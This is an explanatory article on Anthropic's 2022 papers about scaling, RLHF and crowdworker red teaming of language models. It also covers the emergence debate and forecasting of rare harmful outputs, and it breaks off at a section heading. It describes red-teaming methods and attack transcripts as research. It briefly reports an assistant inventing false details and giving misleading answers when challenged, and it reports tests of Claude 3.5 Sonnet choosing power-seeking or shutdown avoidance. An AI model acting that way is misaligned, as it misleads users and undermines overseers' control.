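# Anthropic's 2022 work on red teaming, harmful outputs and unpredictable capabilities

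## What did Anthropic publish in 2022, and what came before it?

In 2022 the artificial intelligence company Anthropic published three linked papers on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and its own Claude. The papers cover how these models change as developers make them bigger, how to train a model to be useful without being harmful, and what people can get a model to write when they try to make it misbehave. Anthropic also released two datasets from the work, which readers often confuse.

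In February, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) published the first paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. It argued that developers can forecast how well a larger model will do on average, but not which particular abilities it will gain or what it will write, which makes its harms hard to foresee. They presented it that June in Seoul at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In April, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which showed that training on human judgments of helpfulness and harm could turn a language model into a working assistant without weakening the larger models on standard tests.

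The third paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), is about red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find and fix its faults. For the study, 324 online crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies from models of several sizes and kinds. Among models trained on human judgments, the larger ones were harder to get harmful replies from, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic released the 38,961 conversations in August. Red teaming began in United States military simulations of the 1960s as a way to anticipate Soviet threats, according to the survey *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024).

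### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The calculation depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion.

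Training of this kind rewards only accurate prediction, so a model that has had no other training may continue an insult as readily as a recipe. Developers have two main ways to make it behave more like an assistant. One is to write a prompt, a text that comes before the user's message. If the prompt contains several dialogues in which an assistant answers politely, the model will tend to continue in the same style, without any change to its parameters. The other is to fine-tune the model, which changes its parameters by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

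Fine-tuning needs examples of good behavior, and for many tasks people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can define one. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to help most where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize." They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which workers talk to a model that offers two replies at each turn and pick one. The two replies and the worker's choice form a preference pair. Developers then train a second model, the preference model, on many such pairs to score the chosen reply higher than the other. After that, a person doesn't have to make every judgment. The assistant writes replies, the preference model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The preference model only predicts what a particular group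 of workers would have chosen, and the assistant inherits its mistakes.

### Research on harmful outputs before the papers

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the test that most researchers used for abusive text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and had five language models complete each opening 25 times. An automatic classifier called Perspective API scored each opening and completion from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that it was rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic completion (a score of 0.5 or more) for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the harmless ones. These figures reflect the worst of 25 completions rather than the typical one, but a company with millions of users has to consider the worst ones too.

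Gehman and colleagues also tried five ways of making an older model, GPT-2, less toxic. Blocking a list of swear words only reduced the share of harmless openings with a toxic completion from 48% to 43%. The best method reduced it to 17%, but took 14 seconds per completion instead of 0.2. Other researchers soon adopted the test, including a Google team that ran it on a much larger model in *GLaM* (2021). Gehman and colleagues acknowledged that classifiers of the type used in the test overestimate toxicity in texts that mention a minority identity ("I'm a gay man") and in African American English.

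In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues included toxic output in a broader case against building ever larger models. Their table of recent systems runs from 340 million parameters in 2019 to 1.6 trillion in 2021. They objected to the energy this takes and to who is harmed by it, but most of their argument concerns the training text. They argued that more text is not necessarily more representative. GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make things worse, since a blocklist of about 400 "bad words" also removes some pages that gay and transgender people wrote for each other. They also argued that a dataset too large to document can't be corrected, and recommended collecting only as much text as a project has the budget to document properly.

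The "stochastic parrots" in their title are systems that string words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning." Bender and colleagues warned that readers supply the meaning themselves, and so mistake fluent text for the words of someone accountable for it. Their points about data hold even if one rejects this account of what models do. They also argued that an audit with automatic classifiers cannot find every bias, because the auditor has to know in advance which groups and which kinds of insult to look for. Anthropic's later work partly addresses this problem by letting hundreds of people attack a model in their own way, though what they find is limited by their experience.

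DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew up the most complete list of dangers. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- leaks of private or dangerous information
- misinformation
- malicious use, such as fraud or disinformation
- harms from conversation with a humanlike system, such as misplaced trust
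- effects on jobs, access and the environment

Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated." In the first area, they traced the harms to models doing what they were trained to do. A model that accurately imitates human writing will also imitate the prejudice in it. Some of these harms are visible only across many replies, such as when a model writes fantasy stories in which the villain is never a woman. They left out risks that involve superintelligence or depend on abilities several years away.

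RealToxicityPrompts used sentences that people had written for other purposes, but in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) at Facebook asked crowdworkers to deliberately provoke chatbots. Their dataset, BAD, holds 5,784 conversations of about 14 messages each, with bots of 345 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The worker labeled each bot reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. About 40% of all messages were judged offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those, so roughly one bot reply in four was offensive. One remedy the researchers tested was a classifier that detects an unsafe message and makes the bot change the subject ("Hey do you want to talk about something else?"). They recognized that an oversensitive classifier spoils the conversation. Anthropic's researchers met the same problem a year later, with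 models that stayed harmless by being evasive.

Paying people to write attacks is slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), published in February 2022, the same month as Anthropic's first paper, used a language model to write them instead. One DeepMind model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier trained on the BAD data picked out the offensive answers. The classifier flagged 18,444 answers to half a million questions, a rate of 3.7%. When Perez and colleagues trained the questioning model to provoke offensive answers, the rate passed 40%, but by then 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible," as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. In BAD, 36% of the human attackers' opening questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the model's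 first batch, written before that training. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two methods find different faults and complement each other. Their method also misses any harm that the classifier fails to recognize. Ethan Perez, the first author, also co-wrote Anthropic's red-team paper that summer.

### The assistant of December 2021

Anthropic's starting point was *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). It proposed calling an AI system "aligned", meaning that it acts in accordance with human values, if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless." A helpful assistant makes a real attempt at the task and asks for information it lacks. An honest one gives accurate answers and doesn't overstate its confidence or abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, whether direct or implied, and politely refuses to help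 with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Askell and colleagues conceded that the three aims conflict and that people and cultures disagree about what is harmful. In 2022 the company's researchers went further by not defining harm at all and letting each worker decide what counted as harmful.

Askell and colleagues trained seven language models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on the same 400 billion tokens of text. Their simplest alignment method was a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt quickly, and the assistant never refuses anything in it.

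To test the prompt, they drew 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, and had each model complete every opening 25 times. Average toxicity rose steadily with model size when the prompt was absent. Adding the prompt lowered toxicity, and for toxic openings the improvement grew with model size. This simple intervention therefore seemed to reverse the trend toward more toxicity in larger models.

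The comparison calls for some caution because the plain models got only a half-sentence, while the models with the prompt were asked to complete it with "something non-toxic." The results therefore mix the effect of the 14 conversations with the effect of that request. Askell and colleagues also had to stop the prompted models from inventing a grateful reply by the user, because those replies lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt did. On the worst-of-25 measure, with toxic openings, the larger models improved but the smaller ones got worse.

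In the same paper, Askell and colleagues compared training models to imitate good answers with training them to score better answers above worse ones. Scoring worked far better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarizing an article, and often improved more with model size. The two methods performed about equally on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests. Because helpfulness and harm also come in degrees, the result gave Anthropic a reason to move on to human preferences.

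### What the three papers share

All three 2022 papers use this family of models. Deep Ganguli and colleagues used it for the new experiments in the February paper. Ganguli was first author of both that paper and the red-team paper, and had also run the toxicity tests of 2021. The April and August papers are more closely linked, because they describe two sides of one effort. Crowdworkers first attacked the 52-billion-parameter model with the 14-conversation prompt. Their choices between replies helped train a preference model, which helped produce safer assistants, and crowdworkers then attacked those too. This is why 17,739 of the 38,961 released attacks, nearly half, target the same prompted model.

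In the red-team paper, Ganguli and colleagues found that models with the prompt were not significantly harder for live attackers to provoke than plain ones. They noted that this was inconsistent with the 2021 toxicity result. Live attackers can adapt when a model deflects them, unlike the fixed list of half-sentences used in 2021.

People confuse the two datasets because they come partly from the same conversations and are in the same online repository. During an attack, the worker saw two replies at every turn and chose the more harmful one, and each choice produced a preference pair. When the conversation ended, the worker rated how well the attack had gone, and the whole exchange became a transcript.

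| | Preference pairs | Red-team transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| One record | Two replies to the same conversation, and which one the worker chose | A whole conversation, the attacker's description of the plan, and a success rating from 0 to 4 |
| Conversations | Requests for help as well as attacks | Attacks only |
| Main use | Training preference models | Studying how attacks work and which harms they bring out |
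| Release | Helpfulness part with the April paper, harmlessness part later | August 2022 |

Anthropic's transcripts cover about seven times as many conversations as BAD and models up to 19 times as large. They differ less in amount of text, because most of Anthropic's conversations stopped after one to four exchanges. Mixing up the two datasets can do damage. Bai and colleagues noted that the attack conversations get worse as they go on, since the worker kept picking the more harmful reply. A preference model can learn from these choices if its developer treats the other reply as the better one. A developer who fine-tuned an assistant to imitate the transcripts would teach it the harmful replies the attackers wanted.

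## Why did Anthropic call large models both predictable and surprising?

Ganguli and colleagues found it paradoxical that developers can forecast a larger model's average performance but not, for example, whether it will add three-digit numbers correctly. They traced this combination to four features of large generative models:

- Smooth general improvement: average prediction error falls steadily as developers add parameters, training text and computing power.
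- Abrupt specific capabilities: an ability that is almost absent in smaller models can appear over a short range of size.
- Open-ended inputs: users can type anything, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for it.
- Open-ended outputs: even when the question is fixed, nobody can say in advance what the model will write.

Smooth improvement makes the models predictable, and the other three features make them surprising.

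### Scaling laws

Researchers measure a language model's prediction error with a quantity called loss. For each token in a test text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows as the probability shrinks. They then average these losses over a large and varied body of text to get a single number for the model.

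A scaling law is a formula for how that number falls as the model grows. In its simplest form, a model with N parameters has the loss

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^α

where N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log N₀ − α log N, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. If both axes of a plot are logarithmic, so that each step along them is a multiplication by ten, the models therefore lie on a line. A developer can extend the line to sizes that nobody has trained yet. With an α of 0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in parameters would cut the loss by about 21%. The line can't go on forever, because text is never perfectly predictable, and fuller versions of the formula add a constant for the error that no model can remove.

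Lines of this kind fit the amount of training text and computing power as well as the number of parameters, over several powers of ten. Ganguli and colleagues compared the three to ingredients in a chemical reaction. Increasing them together gives a steady improvement, but a shortage of one limits the gain from the others.

Low loss is not valuable in itself, so the argument also needs a link between loss and useful work. To test this, the researchers had Anthropic's models predict film ratings from MovieLens, a standard set of one million ratings, without training them for the task. The typical error fell smoothly with model size, from 1.06 to 0.94, compared with 1.91 for random guessing and 0.82 for the best specialized system. Extending the trend, the researchers estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the specialized system. That forecast is useful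 because it gives developers a good reason not to build one for this purpose.

Performance across many tasks is much less closely tied to model size. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) compared DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher with smaller models trained on the same text. Of 152 tasks, Gopher beat the best smaller model by more than 25% on 79, beat it by less than that on 57, and did no better on the other 16. Mathematics and logical reasoning were among the areas that gained least.

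### Jumps on single tasks

A smooth average can hide a jump because any one task is a tiny part of the text that goes into the average. Suppose that one token in 100,000 belongs to an addition problem. A model could go from hopeless to perfect at addition, and its average loss would hardly move. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a whole season. They gave three examples from other researchers' work:

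| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters | 8% at 13 billion, 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU, Gopher | Under 30% correct below 6 billion parameters | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs, Google models | 6% of attempts succeed at 68 billion parameters | 13% at 138 billion |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from history to medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

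The examples are weaker evidence of sudden jumps than they look. DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, which leaves a fortyfold gap where the score rises. The score may have jumped at some size in that gap or climbed steadily across it.

Forecasters also came fairly close to predicting the Gopher result. In September 2021, 73 forecasters on a prediction platform expected, on average, that the best system would reach 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Rae and colleagues reported Gopher's 60% in December 2021, between six and eighteen months earlier than the forecasters expected. They were predicting the progress of a whole field, which is different from predicting what happens when one company enlarges one model.

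The programming example comes from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* by Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), which gives the larger size as 137 billion parameters. They paid crowdworkers to write 974 simple programming problems, had each model attempt every test problem 80 times, and ran the resulting programs to see whether they worked. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded, which rose unevenly with model size. But the share of problems that a model solved at least once rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, reaching about 60% for the largest model.

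Both figures describe the same programs, but the second is smoother because it picks up weak abilities. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts looks useless by the first measure, yet has about a 55% chance of solving the problem at least once in 80 attempts. So whether the models' programming ability seemed to grow suddenly or steadily depended partly on how the researchers counted successes. That choice became the main issue in the later dispute.

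Ganguli and colleagues reported, from what they called anecdotal experience, that jumps occurred "in only a minority of tasks" but weren't especially rare. They said it was unclear when or why this happened and called for a systematic study.

### Abilities that nobody has looked for

Even a model of fixed size can cause surprises because its inputs are open-ended. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 that its makers had fine-tuned for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right wording they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them indirect access to GPT-3 when few people had direct access. In 2020 the game's creator, Nick Walton, publicly noted that people were using it to test GPT-3. He called it a poor test, partly because the older GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any custom opening. The makers had released a far more general product than they had designed. Ganguli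 and colleagues made the same point with an experiment in which language models predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use nobody had designed them for.

To illustrate open-ended outputs, Anthropic's researchers asked the company's 2021 assistant to tell them something offensive. It instead listed offenses by other AI systems, but misstated the date and nature of a failure by IBM's Watson and invented the details of what Microsoft's chatbot Tay had done. When they asked if it was sure, the assistant gave misleading answers and questioned their authority to ask. The researchers hadn't requested false information about IBM, and a test for offensive language would have missed it.

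### Predictable returns and unpredictable risks

Ganguli and colleagues argued that predictability and surprise have opposite effects on a company. The cost and result of most speculative research are uncertain. With a scaling law, a company can estimate in advance both the cost of a larger model and its average improvement, which makes the investment much easier to justify. Scientific interest and prestige also motivate companies to build larger models. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, models of similar or greater size followed from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea, and Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China.

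Safety testing doesn't benefit from scaling laws in the same way. Small models are cheap to study, but engineers can't use them to examine an ability that only the full-sized model has. By the time that model exists, the company has paid for it and has strong reasons to release it.

The argument about investment has stronger support than the one about danger. The abilities that appeared suddenly were adding numbers, answering exam questions and writing short programs, which the researchers acknowledged are harmless. They inferred that harmful abilities might appear just as suddenly, but they had no example of this. In their own experiments on racial bias and toxic text, the harm grew fairly smoothly with model size.

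### Emergent abilities

Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave abrupt capabilities a name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They also collected a much longer list of examples, from GPT-3, Gopher, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and other model families. On their plots, performance stays close to random guessing over a wide range of computing power and then climbs well above that level.

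One of their cases shows how such a rise can mislead experts. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown a single example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different design. Google's later model PaLM has the same general design as GPT-3, and it scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

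Some methods also worked only in large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved its answers only once the model had around 100 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues noted that abilities aren't tied to a fixed model size. On 14 tasks, PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggested that better training text and design changes might explain this. This makes prediction harder in one respect, because a safety team can't assume that a model is harmless just because a larger one lacked a dangerous ability.

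### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

In the most influential reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. They started from the scaling law. If the loss per token, L, falls smoothly as a model grows, then the probability of getting a single token right, p = e^(−L), rises smoothly too. Suppose that an answer is four tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p⁴.

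| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all four are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.4 |

The last column shows that the model improves by the same amount in every row. Yet the all-or-nothing score rises from 6% to 66%, with most of the gain at the end. The effect is larger for longer answers.

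The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look less sudden. If we treat each sum as three independent digits, which is only roughly right, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of single digits right. That is still fast progress, but not the sudden appearance after "several orders of magnitude of nothing" that Ganguli and colleagues described.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation by asking four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers showed the familiar jump when they marked each answer as entirely right or wrong, but improved smoothly when they marked the same answers by the number of wrong tokens.

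They also found that small models scored zero partly because the tests were too short. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly will score zero on about nine out of ten 100-question tests. With more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

They then checked more widely, using BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many researchers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under only two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option first. They also deliberately produced a jump in small networks that reconstruct images. The error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" suddenly appeared.

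Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that there was no evidence in larger models that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts." The institute's article went further and suggested that the concern about unpredictable abilities could perhaps be dropped. Schaeffer and colleagues were more cautious in their paper, writing that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but that they were not saying large models can't have emergent ones.

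That caution is reasonable because all-or-nothing marking often matches what people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. A model's usefulness or danger can therefore jump even if the underlying skill has grown smoothly. The finding suggests that a developer who tracks that skill may see the jump coming.

Wei and colleagues had already considered in 2022 whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way tasks are scored. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the right answers was improving even in small models whose scores were still flat. But that improvement did not let them predict the model size at which scores would start to rise sharply. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the scoring argument had fully explained away emergence.

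### Thresholds in loss

The most direct reply came from researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 tasks, often at many points during training, which gave them far more data than the few model sizes in the Gopher family. They then plotted performance against loss instead of size.

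Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight of the tasks, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it was no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese.

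To answer the mirage argument, Du and colleagues also scored the two exams by the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can rise by any small amount, and still found the threshold. They also explained why another graded measure, the Brier score, can improve when a model gets no better at picking the right option. The score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is better only because the model is less confident. This matters because Schaeffer and colleagues had relied on the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappear.

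The results support a modified version of the 2022 claim. The models' MMLU scores stay flat up to a threshold and then rise gradually, so "delayed" describes the improvement better than "abrupt." Some apparent jumps may also come only from gaps between model sizes. On the high-school level of RACE, a set of reading exams for Chinese school students, the Gopher models' scores appear to leap from 30.6% at 7.1 billion parameters to 71.6% at 280 billion. But in the models Du and colleagues trained, RACE was one of the tasks that improved smoothly from the beginning.

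A threshold in loss also makes part of the problem predictable. If an ability appears when loss falls below a value η, and loss follows a scaling law with an irreducible part L∞, then the ability appears at

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters, for a fixed amount of training text. A developer who knows η can calculate the size. The trouble is that researchers find η only after some model has passed it. The value of 2.2 also holds only for this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens, and Du and colleagues warned that loss figures from different training texts are not directly comparable. They checked graded measures on the exams alone, so the evidence that the threshold is real is weaker for the mathematics problems.

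### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Later reviews have not settled the dispute. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a right-or-wrong measure but grows steadily on a finer one. The answer depends partly on the definition of "emergent". Wei and colleagues required only that small models lack an ability and large ones have it, while Schaeffer and colleagues disputed a claim about sharp and unpredictable change. An ability can therefore be emergent in Wei's sense without appearing sharply and unpredictably.

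*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the mirage argument, the loss thresholds and a third position, from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. On this view, larger models are mainly better at using the examples. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still called emergent abilities one of the most interesting effects of scale, but described their suddenness as contested.

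The evidence so far favors a middle position. Scoring rules and short tests explain many of the early examples, including much of the GPT-3 arithmetic results. They don't explain why performance on some tasks stays at chance, even on a graded measure, until loss is low enough. None of the three camps can list, before training, the abilities a larger model will gain.

### Forecasting rare behavior

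Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of predicting how often a finished model will misbehave once many people use it. A company may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the failures that such a test would miss. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and one member, Jared Kaplan, had also co-written the 2022 paper.

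Like Schaeffer and colleagues, they looked for a graded quantity underlying a yes-or-no result. A single reply either contains dangerous instructions or doesn't, but replies to the same query can vary, and each query has some probability of producing a dangerous one, even if the model nearly always refuses. These small probabilities add up over many queries, so if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

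The worst queries usually matter most, so Jones and colleagues studied how the highest probability of a harmful reply grows with the number of queries. They found another roughly straight line on a log-log plot, between the number of queries and the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of about 3 in 100,000. The negative logarithm (to base ten) has fallen by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5. If it keeps falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 100,000 will have a chance of about 3 in 1,000. The actual method fits the line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test set and extends it in the same way.

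To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made predictions from a small sample, and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, forecasts for the worst query were that close 72% of the time. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the forecasts underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

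They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down under different instructions from the companies using it. The errors were again small, but the test used artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to those may not match what it does in practice.

Even with a margin of error as wide as a factor of ten, a developer can sometimes use the forecasts to judge whether to expect a failure in the first week or not for years. The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the ones in the test, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries, and a real release can involve a much larger one.

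Most importantly for the 2022 argument, the method extrapolates over the number of queries, not the size of the model. It can therefore help a company judge a model it has already trained, but not predict the abilities of the next one. The company must also choose which behavior to measure before it can make a forecast, so the method can't help with abilities nobody has thought to look for, like those AI Dungeon's players found.

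## How were racial bias and toxicity used as evidence about scale?

Ganguli and colleagues ran two experiments on social harm for the February paper. One illustrated the risks of open-ended inputs by having language models predict which criminal defendants would commit another crime. The other illustrated the risks of open-ended outputs by having the models continue sentences from the web and using software to score the results for toxicity. In both, the harm grew with model size, even though larger models predict text more accurately.

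### Predicting who will reoffend

COMPAS is a proprietary program that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime within two years. It uses 137 facts about the defendant, but not race. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared its scores with the later records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and reported that the scores were inaccurate and racially biased. Two years later, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of defendants to people with little or no experience of criminal justice, whose predictions were about as inaccurate and biased as those of COMPAS.

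Ganguli and colleagues combined ProPublica's data with Dressel and Farid's wording, and put the question to language models instead of people:

1. They wrote a short description of each defendant, giving sex, age, current charge, prior convictions and juvenile charges. It ended by asking whether the person would commit another crime within two years.
2. They made a second version that also stated the defendant's race.
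3. Before each question, they placed 50 randomly chosen descriptions with the correct answers, less than 1% of the data. The model's parameters did not change.
4. They took the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1.
5. They compared the result with what the defendant had actually done, and with the COMPAS prediction.

They repeated this with plain language models of increasing size, up to 52 billion parameters. To measure bias, they used the false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the system expected to:

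false positive rate = wrongly flagged / (wrongly flagged + correctly cleared)

Dividing the rate for Black defendants by the rate for white defendants gives a ratio, which is 1 when this error is equally common in both groups.

| | Accuracy | False positives, Black | False positives, white | Stated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 45% | 24% | 1.92 |
| 52B model, race left out | 63% | not given | not given | 1.5 |
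| 52B model, race included | 63% | 30% | 12.6% | 2.21 |

The last row contains an error. Dividing 30 by 12.6 gives 2.38, not 2.21, and rounding can't explain the difference. The published conference version has the same mismatch. A white rate of 13.6% would give 2.21, so one digit may be a misprint. Both 2.21 and 2.38 are above the COMPAS ratio, so the error doesn't change the comparison.

A larger problem is that the comparison with COMPAS depends on measuring the racial gap as a ratio. Ganguli and colleagues called the largest model "even less equitable than COMPAS" when the description included race, but noted that it wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups as likely to reoffend. Measured as a difference, the gap was smaller for the model than for COMPAS, at about 17 percentage points compared with 21. The model's lower accuracy also implies that it missed more of the people who did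 reoffend.

Accuracy rose with model size, while the false positive ratio started increasing smoothly at around 12 billion parameters. We should expect some link between the two, because a model that answers at random makes mistakes equally often for both groups and can't show this kind of bias until it has some skill at the task.

Stating the defendant's race did not significantly change the model's accuracy, but it raised the ratio from 1.5 to 2.21. In Dressel and Farid's experiment, stating race did not significantly affect people's accuracy or fairness. Ganguli and colleagues thought the model had probably picked up racial bias from both the 50 examples and its original training text.

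The researchers also tried a second measure of fairness, which compares the accuracy of predictions for Black and white defendants. It showed no clear trend with model size, although the largest models did slightly worse than COMPAS. The finding that bias grows with scale therefore rests on one of the two measures. The researchers acknowledged that many other measures exist and that no algorithm can satisfy them all. They also warned that such datasets contain errors and biases, which make them a poor basis for claims about real courts.

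Ganguli and colleagues agreed with critics that no one should use machine learning, including language models, to predict reoffending. They chose the task because its problems were glaring, which made it a clear example of a harmful ability that nobody had planned.

### Toxic text

For the toxicity experiment, the researchers closely followed Anthropic's test of 2021, again using 1,000 toxic and harmless openings from RealToxicityPrompts and 25 continuations of each from every model. An open-source detector called Detoxify gave every continuation a score from 0 to 1. They then fitted a simple formula to the scores:

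toxicity = effect of model size + effect of a toxic opening + error

The formula separates the model's influence from the opening's. The effect of size rose smoothly but stayed small, between roughly 0.02 and 0.06. Ganguli and colleagues said it was unclear how much difference people would notice.

The formula has only one effect for each model size, so it can't show whether larger models had become more abusive in general or just better at continuing existing abuse. The second explanation would fit how the models work, since a model that imitates text more accurately continues an insult more faithfully. DeepMind had found a very similar trend in its Gopher models, which suggests that the trend wasn't peculiar to Anthropic's. But in the red-team study later that year, plain models showed no clear trend with size when people attacked them in conversation.

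The smooth rise in toxicity is also an odd example of unpredictability. No one can say in advance what a model will write in a given reply, but a developer could extend the toxicity trend to a larger model much as one extends a scaling law. The experiment shows that average harm can grow predictably while performance improves, which is a different worry from unpredictability.

### From gradual harms to sudden ones

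Both harms grew gradually, so neither experiment supports the most alarming claim in the February paper, that harmful abilities could appear suddenly in larger models. That claim rests on an analogy with harmless skills such as arithmetic. The analogy is plausible because a model learns harmful and harmless skills from the same text by the same process, and some skills, such as programming, can be used for either harmful or harmless ends. But it can't be used to predict how often dangerous abilities would appear suddenly, or which ones would.

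Ganguli and colleagues wrote that the reoffending experiment was about bias and also about "the emergence of the ability to perform this task at all." Nobody had built the models to assess defendants, so an ordinary safety test would not have covered that ability. A harmful ability that grew slowly can still surprise a developer because no one was measuring it.

This reply is sound, but it concerns open-ended inputs rather than sudden jumps in ability. Testers can find an overlooked ability by trying a wider range of tasks on the models they have, including small ones, whereas one that truly emerged suddenly would not show up in small models at all. Ganguli and colleagues conflated the two when they suggested that "such abrupt emergence" probably occurs in other areas, although accuracy in this experiment rose gradually. The ability was also modest, since the researchers supplied 50 solved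 examples and untrained people had done about as well as COMPAS.

### Can a model correct its own bias?

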